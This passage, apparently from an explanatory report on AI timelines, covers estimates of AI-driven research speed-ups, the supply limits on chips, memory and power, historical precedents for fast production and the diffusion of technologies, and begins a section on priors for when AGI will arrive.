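Cotra uses METR's estimate to infer how much AI speeds up the work of Anthropic's staff. Part of the progress comes from bigger training runs, and that part did not speed up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She widens this range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour speed-up must be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.

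She then raises her estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The equation for research effort shows how strong this effect can be if research input has been doubling every year, efficiency doubles whenever cumulative input does, and AI suddenly quadruples the input. Progress is four times as fast as before at first, but only 1.6 times as fast after a year and 1.2 times after two. To sustain a faster pace, AI has to help more each year than it did the year before.

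Cotra notes that a tenfold speed-up is close to the twelvefold one that Anthropic's staff report, but the match is only weak evidence for the tenfold figure. The polls asked people about their own work, so their answers are closer to a measure of how fast they finish the tasks they now choose than to a measure of serial labour acceleration. METR's trial also found that people could be wrong even about whether AI had helped them.

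AI's contribution to research could keep growing because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the algorithms again. Whether this loop sustains itself depends on the returns to research effort. Suppose AI does all the research labour, the company gets no more chips, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the labour those chips can supply. With Redwood's weight of 0.55 on labour, research input then rises by only 46 per cent per doubling, because the number of experiments stays the same. Progress speeds up if the returns are above about 1.8 and slows down if they are below it. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate is just above that threshold and Tadepalli's is well below it, but both estimates' ranges include it.

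The calculation treats better AI only as extra copies of the same researcher. If each generation also chooses better experiments, the loop can sustain itself with lower returns. A growing supply of chips would also help. Cotra thinks AI will by default help researchers more and more as it improves. In her simplest extrapolation, the acceleration compounds into superintelligence within a year. Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report.

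METR's findings give some support to the loop. It saw no strong diminishing returns, and the newest internal models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. But people still direct the work at Anthropic, so METR assessed a company with very good AI assistants. No one has yet observed a loop in which AI supplies all the labour. One year is also too short to distinguish a sustained acceleration from the early part of a burst like the one in the example. If Anthropic's pace is still double the old one in late 2027, and its staff and chips have grown no faster than before, AI's contribution must have kept growing all year.

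## How fast chips, power and machines can be produced

Even if AI did all the thinking in AI research, the chips it runs on would still have to be made. Before general AI exists, developers need chips for experiments and training, and a shortage makes each round longer or leaves researchers waiting between rounds. Afterwards, companies need chips to run the finished system, and the number of chips limits how much work it can do. General AI would be invented once a single copy worked, but changing an economy would take millions of copies. A company can switch the same cluster of chips from training a model to running it.

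### From the chip factory to the power station

Making AI hardware involves several industries, each with its own delays. Most of the table's estimates come from Epoch AI, including its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Analysts measure computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

| Stage | Time needed to add capacity | Growth | Position in 2026 |
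|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | About 2 years to upgrade one, 4 to 5 to build one | 8% a year at TSMC, 2014 to 2023 | AI chips use a small share |
| Advanced packaging | No reliable public figure | 30 to 100% a year | AI chips use nearly all of it |
| Fast memory | Perhaps 2 years, if it resembles a factory upgrade | 45 to 60% a year (forecasts) | Sold out |
| Data centres | 1 to 2 years, up to 3 for the largest | Record computing capacity doubles every 7 months | Largest sites near a million H100 equivalents |
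| Grid connection | About 5 years in the US queue, 10 for a new transmission line | No comparable figure | Some companies generate their own power |
| Power stations | 2 to 3 years for a large one | Record power capacity at one site doubles every 10 months | Largest sites use about 1 gigawatt |

A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits onto silicon wafers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips. It can expand an existing fab by adding machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML. These machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive and then need installing and adjusting. Building a new fab takes longer, partly because of permits.

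AI chips have grown much faster than TSMC's total output because they started from a small share of it. In 2025 the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced processor output, by Epoch AI's estimate. They could therefore expand about eightfold by outbidding the makers of phones and other devices. If their share grew 2.5-fold a year, that room would last a little over two years, although better designs get more computing from each wafer and would stretch it. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

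Packaging joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. In 2024 TSMC planned to more than double its monthly packaging capacity within a year, and then to increase it by 60 per cent a year through 2026. The four designers used more than 90 per cent of both packaging and fast memory in 2025, so they can no longer grow much by taking capacity from other customers.

Memory is the tightest of these limits. Suppliers were on course to double or triple output in 2024, but largely by converting lines that had made ordinary memory. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, all three major suppliers have effectively sold out and the shortage should last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the supplier SK Hynix, and even for the machines to equip them. If a line takes two years to set up, one funded at the end of 2026 will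 start producing memory at the end of 2028.

Data centres can be built faster. xAI built its Colossus site in 122 days, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites usually take under two years to go from empty land to operation. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest site rose from about 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. The largest site planned for January 2028 would have 3.7 million. If capacity kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about five million by then, so the known plans imply a modest slowdown unless companies announce bigger sites.

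Connecting a site to the grid can take longer than building it. In 2024 a new American power station waited about five years for a grid connection, and electrical transformers took up to two years to arrive. A company can avoid much of this delay by generating power on site, but that can cause disputes. When Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania data centre, two utilities objected that the data centre would avoid paying its share of the grid's costs. Cost is less of an obstacle than delay. Epoch AI estimated that power would cost only about 40 per cent as much as the chips in 2030, even if developers paid for all the new power stations themselves.

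### How the limits forecast in 2024 have held up

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by then. It expected power to limit growth first and chip production second. Training data and the time taken by sequential steps seemed likely to allow runs at least that large, although the low end of the data estimate was below 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

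Two years later, the target still looks reachable. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching the study's figure by the end of 2030 would take a 400-fold increase, or about threefold growth a year from mid-2025. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

The chip forecast now looks cautious. A run of that size needs almost 20 million H100 equivalents. The study assumed that one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, so the world would need about 100 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a total of more than 15 million in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total tripled during 2025, so about 10 million were added that year. According to Epoch AI, new capacity has been growing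 about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, manufacturers would add 25 million in 2026 and over 60 million in 2027, and the total would pass 100 million around the end of 2027. If sales stopped growing after 2026, the total would still pass 100 million in 2029.

The study's power estimates also seem cautious. It allowed for about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres in the United States by 2030, and AI was already drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide by July 2026. The study estimated that its 2030 training run would need 6 gigawatts. The largest site already has about 1.1 gigawatts, and if that record keeps doubling every ten months, a single site could supply the run in 2028.

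So far, memory has been a tighter constraint than electricity, the reverse of what the study expected for 2030. Electricity could still become the tighter constraint by then, because a 6-gigawatt site is much harder to connect than a 1-gigawatt one. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also finds that growth can continue to 2030, but lists shortages of chips or energy and a loss of investor confidence among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

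### Longer waits for investors

Spending might slow even if factories could deliver. Epoch AI argued in a 2025 article on lead times that nobody will commit a trillion dollars at once to something with such uncertain returns. Investors will instead pay for perhaps ten times as much compute and see what it earns before deciding on the next tenfold increase. Each increase takes longer to deliver than the last. A company can rent $30 million of chips almost immediately, but $3 billion requires a new data centre, and $300 billion may require a new fab.

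The article estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI then had over $15 billion of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have reached a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, which the article adjusts to about 2035. That growth takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would delay the date by only about two years. The rest of the five-year delay comes from letting the waits accumulate along the way. The article's figures are also loose, since a later passage implies eight months per tenfold increase rather than a year, and allows that it could be four.

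The slowdown had not appeared in the leading companies' spending by late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Across the whole market, however, growth in new capacity has slowed from about sixfold in 2023. The big cloud companies were also on course to spend more on construction and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses brought in. They can borrow the difference for a while, but lenders may want to see returns before lending more, as the article predicts.

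### How many years a compute slowdown would add

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned slower compute growth into a delay in METR's time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute. Training compute raises it directly, and experiment compute raises it by producing better algorithms. Since both kinds of progress depend on compute, the rule is simple:

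*future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)*

Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute slows from doubling every six months to doubling every twelve, a horizon that doubled every seven months will double every fourteen.

The rule works only if the horizon responds to compute as strongly in future as it has in the past. Whitfill and colleagues checked this by comparing models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where models differ in size but use the same methods. Ten times as much training compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with some flattening at the top. Two families are not much evidence. If the forecast allows for the flattening, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

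The slowdown scenario is based on OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. Compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Growth beyond 2030 is assumed to continue at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030. In this scenario, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer at 80 per cent because that milestone was already further away, so more of the remaining progress has to happen during the slow years.

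That also means the delay depends heavily on how fast horizons are growing now. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours in December 2025, and a working month of about 167 hours is five doublings away. If horizons double every seven months, as in the study, AI reaches a one-month horizon in late 2028. If they double every four months, it does so in August 2027, before the slowdown begins, and this milestone is not delayed. METR's original paper on horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), likewise found that a one-month horizon would arrive 4.8 years later if horizons took twice as long to double, but only 0.6 years later if every measured horizon were halved.

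The model leaves out research labour. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50, so the omission hardly matters as long as people do the research, but it could matter much more if AI does. The model rules out a loop in which AI improves its own algorithms without more chips, while Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues there is a good chance that a shortage of compute would not hold such a loop back. Estimates of how well researchers can replace experiments are too uncertain to settle which is right. The delay of four to seven years is best read as an estimate of what happens if OpenAI's projection is right and experiments remain the bottleneck.

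### How many AI workers the chips could run

Once general AI exists, the number of copies that can run at once is

*AI workers = inference capacity / capacity used by each worker*

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's 3.4 million Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second if they all ran the open model Kimi K2.6. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. These chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute. The range is wide because a model runs more slowly when it has to take more text into account. With 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, which is typical of AI agents that write code, the chips could produce 6 billion tokens a second.

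If one AI worker writes 35 tokens a second without a break, the chips could run about 170 million workers. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users find acceptable.

| Capacity (tokens per second) | Workers at 35 tokens a second | Workers at 350 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 17 million | 1.7 million |
| 6 billion | 170 million | 17 million |
| 60 billion | 1.7 billion | 170 million |

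The number of AI workers that can run at once is the total inference capacity divided by the capacity each worker needs. Epoch AI expects the world's inference capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, so a tenfold increase would take just under two years. A company might use up that whole gain by moving to a larger model, or by having each worker try ten approaches to every problem.

Because these AI workers run continuously, 170 million of them put in the hours of about 700 million people working 40 hours a week. At 35 tokens a second, each writes about three million a day, roughly three times what the average Meta employee used in one month for which figures exist. But not all these chips could go to new workers, because existing users already wanted between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, and demand was growing about tenfold a year. A single developer would also have far fewer chips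 than the world total, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025.

Kimi K2.6 is not general AI, and general AI may need much more computing per token. If it does, the first copies will be scarce and expensive. Davidson's definition of AGI requires a system to cost no more than people do, so a system that matched people at every cognitive task could still fall short of it until manufacturers made enough hardware to bring the cost down.

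### Ships, penicillin and the atomic bomb

The Second World War shows how fast output can grow when a government puts production ahead of cost. The United States needed to build cargo ships faster than German submarines could sink them, so it ordered a simple standard design, the Liberty ship. Workers took about eight months to build the first, which was delivered in December 1941. By 1943 the average build time was around six weeks. Eighteen yards had built 2,710 by the end of the programme in 1945.

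Economists long treated the Liberty ships as a textbook case of learning through practice, the effect that experience curves are supposed to capture. In 2001 the economist Peter Thompson found in archival records that a large part of the productivity gain came from equipment the yards added after production began. A smaller part came from lower quality, which showed in cracked hulls. Experience did help, but a forecaster who credited it with the whole gain would overestimate how much a factory could improve by building more units without adding machines.

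Mass-producing penicillin required inventing a new manufacturing process. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but only in 1940 did Oxford scientists show that the purified drug protected infected mice. The next year, researchers in Peoria, Illinois, began looking for ways to grow the mould in bulk. They fed it a by-product of corn processing and later found a more productive strain on a melon, while drug companies learned to grow it in deep tanks instead of shallow bottles. American output rose 79-fold, from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944, and then fourfold to more than 6,800 billion in 1945. The first increase was so large because output had been tiny and the new process came into use all at once.

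The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on production. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $1.9 billion. More than 80 per cent of that went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made enriched uranium and plutonium, and about 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. The US Army took charge of the project in 1942, and scientists tested the first bomb in July 1945. By early August 1945 the plants had supplied enough material for the test and the two bombs dropped on Japan.

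The project was quick partly because construction and research overlapped. Engineers built plants for several methods of enriching uranium before anyone knew which would work best, while Los Alamos designed the weapons. Doing this work in sequence would have been cheaper but slower. AI companies take a similar risk when they order data centres for models they have not yet designed, which keeps much of the hardware delay from adding to the total development time.

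AI hardware may have less room for a wartime surge than these cases suggest, because it is already growing at roughly a wartime pace. Denain and Rivière (2026) calculate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the wartime surge and 2.8-fold a year during it. New AI computing capacity has been growing 2.5-fold a year in peacetime. This comparison overstates the growth in chip production, since some of the new capacity comes from better chips rather than more of them.

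### Robots that build robots

A forecast that includes physical work also has to allow for the production of robots. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, expect general AI to expand industry in stages. In the first stage, AI directs human workers. They estimate that this could double each worker's output, better-run organisations could triple output, and people moving into manual jobs could double it again. Together these would multiply physical output by about ten within a few years.

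Robots then take over the physical work and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar argue that the stock of robots and factories could double in about a year with current physical technology and all the thinking automated. The doublings would come faster as the technology improved. They expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, a hundredfold increase in robots takes about 4.7 years, compared with 6.6 years at a steady doubling every year. In a final stage, they imagine nanotechnology, machines that build things on a very small scale.

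Robot production is starting from a small base. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers produced 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most of the robots were for research and marketing because few could do useful work. Factories also produced about 570,000 robotic arms, but at recent growth rates, annual output of arms takes eight years to double.

Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became so useful at the end of 2027 that demand was almost unlimited. Building new factories would take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Parts would be the next problem. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, precision gears that turn a motor's speed into force, and the world's current output of two types would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. By the end of 2030, manufacturers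 could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. Making ten million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

These figures do not contradict a one-year doubling time, because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they leave out robots building robots. But on these figures, that loop would start from a few million robots, in a world with billions of manual workers, and the first years would be spent building factories and making gears.

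One reader of *The industrial explosion* on LessWrong thought that superintelligent engineers would learn more from each doubling of production than the historical figures suggest. Another argued that a solar-powered factory might double much more slowly than Davidson and Hadshar's fastest cases, because it has to collect the energy needed to build a copy of itself. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to very rapid economic growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but it left open how strictly governments would regulate AI and how much physical bottlenecks would slow production.

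## How long earlier technologies took

A forecaster can look at how long whole technologies took in the past instead of adding up the parts of a timeline. The answer depends a good deal on which events count as the start and the end. For solar power, physicists established in the late 1870s that light can produce an electric current in selenium. Bell Laboratories built a practical silicon cell in 1954, and a year later it used a solar panel to power telephone lines in Georgia. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) dates the arrival of commercial solar power on the German grid to 1991 and its widespread use in Germany to 2009. Solar power therefore took one year from the silicon cell to the telephone lines, 37 years to the German grid and 55 years to widespread use, or about 130 years if the count starts with selenium.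 There is a reasonable case for each figure.

### Projects with a clear goal

The closest precedents for forecasting when a company will first build AGI are projects in which a team set out to build one particular thing. The table lists four famous successes, one failure and one project that is still going.

| Project | Start | End | What counted as done | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1942, when the US Army took charge | July 1945 | A test explosion | 3 |
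| Powered flight | 1899, when the Wright brothers began | December 1903 | A controlled flight with a pilot and an engine | 4½ |
| Apollo | May 1961, when President Kennedy set the goal | July 1969 | Astronauts on the Moon and safely home | 8 |
| Human Genome Project | October 1990 | April 2003 | A sequence of about 92% of the genome | 12½ |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | 1946 | March 1961 | An aircraft that flew on nuclear power | 15, without success |
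| Fusion power | About 1951 | Unfinished in late 2026 | A power station that sells electricity | 75 so far |

The four successes look quick partly because the table uses late start dates. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, six and a half years before the bomb. George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings in 1799, more than a century before the Wrights flew. When Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing, the Soviet Union had already put a man in orbit and American engineers were already working on large rocket engines. Biologists had been sequencing DNA since the 1970s. Choosing a later end date can also make a project longer. Researchers filled the last gaps in the human genome only in 2022, which would make it a project of more than 31 years.

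The main idea therefore existed before each of these periods began. Fusion shows that having the main idea may not be enough. The United States released fusion energy in a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but a power station has to release it in a controlled way, and the hot fuel kept escaping from the magnetic fields around it. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel pellet by hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, announced in 2024 that experiments with its full fuel mixture would start in 2039, and it will not generate electricity even then.

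But fusion research has received less effort than its seventy-five-year history suggests. In 1976 American planners projected that their fastest programme would produce a demonstration reactor by about 1990, and that the lowest level of spending they considered would never produce one. Spending later fell below that level.

The nuclear-powered aircraft program was well funded, at about $1 billion over fifteen years. A bomber carried a working reactor on test flights, but conventional engines powered the plane. The shielding needed to protect the crew was very heavy, and long-range missiles were reducing the military need for the aircraft. Kennedy cancelled the program two months before he asked Congress to support the Moon landing, the project people usually think of when they wonder how fast a determined government can build something.

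### From prototype to ordinary use

Gross and colleagues followed 13 technologies from invention to what they call widespread commercialisation. They date invention to the first laboratory test of a prototype, and widespread commercialisation to when the number in use or, for power stations, the installed capacity first reaches 20 per cent of its peak. The table shows seven of the 13.

| Technology and market | Years from invention to first sales | Years from first sales to widespread use | Total |
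|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television, worldwide | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Video recorder, UK | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| Mobile phone, US | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| Nuclear power, France | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Solar power, Germany | 37 | 18 | 55 |
| Car, US | 23 | 46 | 69 |
| Median of all 13 | 18 | 18 | 32 |

Technologies for generating electricity took a median total of 43 years, compared with 27 for consumer products and other things people use directly. Among the latter, products that replaced something similar took 27 years and entirely new kinds of product took 35.5. Each group has only four or five technologies, but the pattern makes sense, because a replacement can often use what already exists. An LCD television, for example, could use the same sockets, broadcasts and shops as the set it replaced. *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* found a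 similar pattern in 16 energy technologies. Their early period of experiment and market-building lasted 22 years on average and was shorter for ready substitutes. The size and initial cost of the technology did not seem to explain how long this period lasted.

The 69-year figure for the car surprised Gross and colleagues themselves. America had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, the most in their data, and first reached a fifth of that number in 1954. But much of the growth after 1954 came from a larger and richer population. A researcher applying the same rule in 1954, when 53 million vehicles were in use, would have set the threshold at about 11 million. Americans passed that number in the early 1920s, so the car would have taken less than 40 years. The start of sales is also debatable. Gross and colleagues chose the Ford Model T of 1908, though they quote historians who date the industry's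 commercial existence from 1900.

The same rule makes recent technologies look fast, because nobody knows how high their peak will be. The study lists LED light bulbs at 24 years, even though they had not yet reached the threshold and made up only 0.6 per cent of the bulbs in British homes in 2016.

Other researchers have reached quite different totals by choosing different end points. Gross and colleagues cite estimates of 50 to 70 years from invention to a significant market share, and of 80 to 130 years for a whole cluster of energy technologies to dominate the world market. They also cite Benjamin Sovacool, who objects that some energy transitions were quick, such as nuclear power in France and better cooking stoves in rural China. Arnulf Grubler and others replied that most of the quick cases involved technologies that replaced an older one, had already matured in another market or gave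 their users obvious benefits.

### From one country to another

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) used two centuries of data on 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. They usually could not look up when a country got its first tractor or telephone, so they inferred the date from the shape of the country's usage curve, which bends most sharply soon after a technology arrives and later straightens out.

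The spread around an average like this is very wide. In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) reported an average of 47 years and a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies explained 54 per cent of the variance, and differences between countries explained 18 per cent. They also found that adoption had been speeding up over the whole two centuries, so the trend began before computers and the internet.

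*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. Steam and motor ships took 119 years, electricity 49, cars 39, personal computers 14, the internet six and 4G mobile networks two. The abstract gives 15 years for technologies since 2000, which doesn't match the paper's results for 3G and 4G. The averages exclude the 43 per cent of estimates that were implausible or too imprecise.

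Some of this acceleration comes from the choice of start date. The lag for 4G runs from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, while the lag for solar power runs from the laboratory cell of 1954 and comes to 56 years. Measured from solar power's arrival on the German grid in 1991, it would be 19 years. Recent technologies also look faster because the data end in 2023. A technology from 2001 cannot show a lag of more than 22 years, and the average leaves out countries that have yet to adopt it.

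The long decline from 119 years to 14 is too large to explain away like this. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, adds that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release. It spread that quickly because the phones, computers and cables were already there. Where such infrastructure is missing, or regulators have to approve each product, new technologies still take as long as they used to. Genetically modified crops take about 16.5 years from discovery to approval. Nuclear power took 20 years to reach 1 per cent of the French market, and one cleaner way of making iron took 60.

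### Electric motors and factory floors

A country or a company can adopt a technology long before benefiting much from it. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes the best-known case, factory electrification. David, an economic historian, was writing when economists were wondering why computers had not raised productivity. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove machines in American factories. Their share passed half only in the early 1920s, about forty years after Edison's station opened, when manufacturing productivity also began to show clear gains from electrification.

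A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and use lighter, single-story buildings. But this required a new factory, and owners whose old factories were still profitable had little reason to build one soon.

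### Progress that jumped ahead of its trend

Long averages would be a poor guide if technologies often leap forward without warning. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for such leaps and measures their size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new machine that reaches 800 today delivers 100 years of progress in five, so it is 95 years ahead of the trend.

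AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. The researchers drew candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions, for which they offered a bounty, then looked for measures with enough historical data. Twenty of the trends had a leap equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, but some had been so irregular beforehand that a leap meant little. Counting only clear leaps, 16 trends had one of at least ten years, and 12 had one of at least a century.

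Ten events caused all the clear leaps of a century or more: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor from 1987. A trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of such a leap in any given year.

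*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) suggests several explanations for sudden jumps in progress. The Atlantic flight is a case of steady progress that passed a threshold. The Wrights' aircraft of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909, but it could not fly far. Aircraft gained speed and range for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record. In 1919 one finally crossed without stopping, about four times as fast as the best liner. Missiles followed the same pattern. An unpowered missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean at all, so anyone who had watched the separate trend in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

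Nuclear weapons also had a threshold, since a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. They used a new source of energy and had enormous funding. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, but Grace found no clear evidence that they made explosive power cheaper.

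Other leaps happened because someone wanted something unusual. The Germans built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, and accepted a small payload and poor accuracy in return for range. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds and lost money for years. Leaps were most common in secondary features of products, such as the size of a ship, which averaged 4.6 leaps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. Some famous inventions, including penicillin and Whitney's cotton gin, caused no clear leap on the measures AI Impacts tried.

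These numbers overstate how often technologies leap, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain a leap. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately checked 50 technologies and counted a big leap in 12. The author guesses that a third of those would survive a closer look, which would mean about 8 per cent of the technologies had a large, clear leap, compared with 32 per cent of the trends in AI Impacts' sample. The author suspects that even 8 per cent is too high.

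Neither of the two AI trends in the sample, image recognition and computer chess, had a leap equal to ten years of progress. Such a leap is much larger in a fast field, where each year brings more progress. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, which would make the horizon about a billion times as long. AI could therefore jump two years ahead of its trend and surprise most people without meeting the ten-year threshold.

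Leaps also tended to come with a lasting change in the pace of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 at least one such change coincided with a leap. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a forecaster who sees AI jump ahead of its trend should not expect the old pace to return.

### What the record leaves out

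Studies of commercialisation mostly cover technologies that succeeded. Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failed ones, largely because they needed good data. Suppose ten teams start similar projects, four succeed after 5, 10, 15 and 20 years, and the other six still haven't succeeded after 50. A historian who studies the successes will report a median of 12.5 years, but someone who joins one of the teams at the start has a 60 per cent chance of waiting more than 50.

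Lists of important technologies probably also leave out many quick, dull successes, because historians rarely write about things like a pump that a firm designed in eighteen months. The true range of development times is likely to be wider than the record at both ends.

Historians also choose a technology's start date after it has been built. If a company builds AGI in 2030, historians could say it took 74 years from the Dartmouth meeting, 18 from AlexNet (the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012) or 13 from the transformer. Whichever they pick will seem natural by then. In 2026 nobody knows whether the transformer left only a few years of work to do, as the discovery of fission did, or many more, as Cayley's sketch of an airplane did.

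Years are also a poor measure of effort. The Wrights spent less than $1,000 on their aircraft. Their rival Samuel Langley had $50,000 from the War Department, and his machine fell into the Potomac nine days before they flew. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, less than OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 alone. Langley's experience suggests that money cannot replace the right series of experiments, so AI may not develop faster than earlier technologies even though it has more funding than nearly all of them. A lack of money can still cause delay. The first Atlantic telegraph cable failed after about a month in 1858, and the second working one came eight years later, mostly because few people would pay for another attempt.

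### Whether AI belongs with these cases

There is a good case for comparing AI with earlier technologies, because it also develops through repeated trial and correction, needs factories and power stations, and requires customers to learn new ways of working. Enthusiasts in most fields can give reasons why theirs is an exception. Fusion researchers in the 1950s, for example, had respectable reasons for optimism.

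The case against depends on which part of the record one uses. Only the table of projects bears on invention, and it has six entries, chosen because people remember them. AGI might take longer than the successful projects did, because Apollo's engineers could list most of what remained to be done, while AI researchers disagree about what is missing and what would count as AGI. On the other hand, none of those projects produced a tool that could do a growing share of the remaining research, as AI already does inside the companies that develop it. This may be the best reason to expect AI to break the pattern, but past cases can't be used to estimate how much difference it makes.

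Gross and colleagues start counting only once a prototype works. Nobody at Dartmouth had a prototype of AGI, so the seventy years since then cannot count towards the median of 32 years they found. AI also doesn't need to repeat the 18 years that the technologies they studied typically took to get from prototype to market. A company with AGI in its laboratory could sell access over the internet within months, if it had enough chips and judged the system safe to release.

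The record of diffusion is larger and more relevant, and it points to AI spreading quickly but taking longer to produce large gains. Comin and Hobijn's lags and WIPO's account of ChatGPT suggest that AI will reach most countries almost at once. An AI system that takes over an existing job, with the same software and the same manager, is also a ready substitute, and ready substitutes have spread quickly before. The large electric motor was a ready substitute for the steam engine, but factories that changed nothing else gained little from it. Firms that hand old tasks to AI may likewise see modest gains until they reorganise the work around it. Factories took about forty years to reorganise, partly because owners waited for buildings to wear out. An accounting firm has much less to rebuild, but its clients, regulators and staff still expect the work to be done in a certain way.

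## How the historical record is turned into a probability

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) offers a way to turn a list of past durations into a probability that AGI will be built in the next ten years. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard each year only how much effort went into AI research and that nobody had built AGI. The probability this person should give to AGI is a prior, meaning a probability held before looking at more specific evidence. Davidson calls it semi-informative because it uses general knowledge about how hard research is, but nothing about what AI systems can do.

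### Laplace and the sunrise

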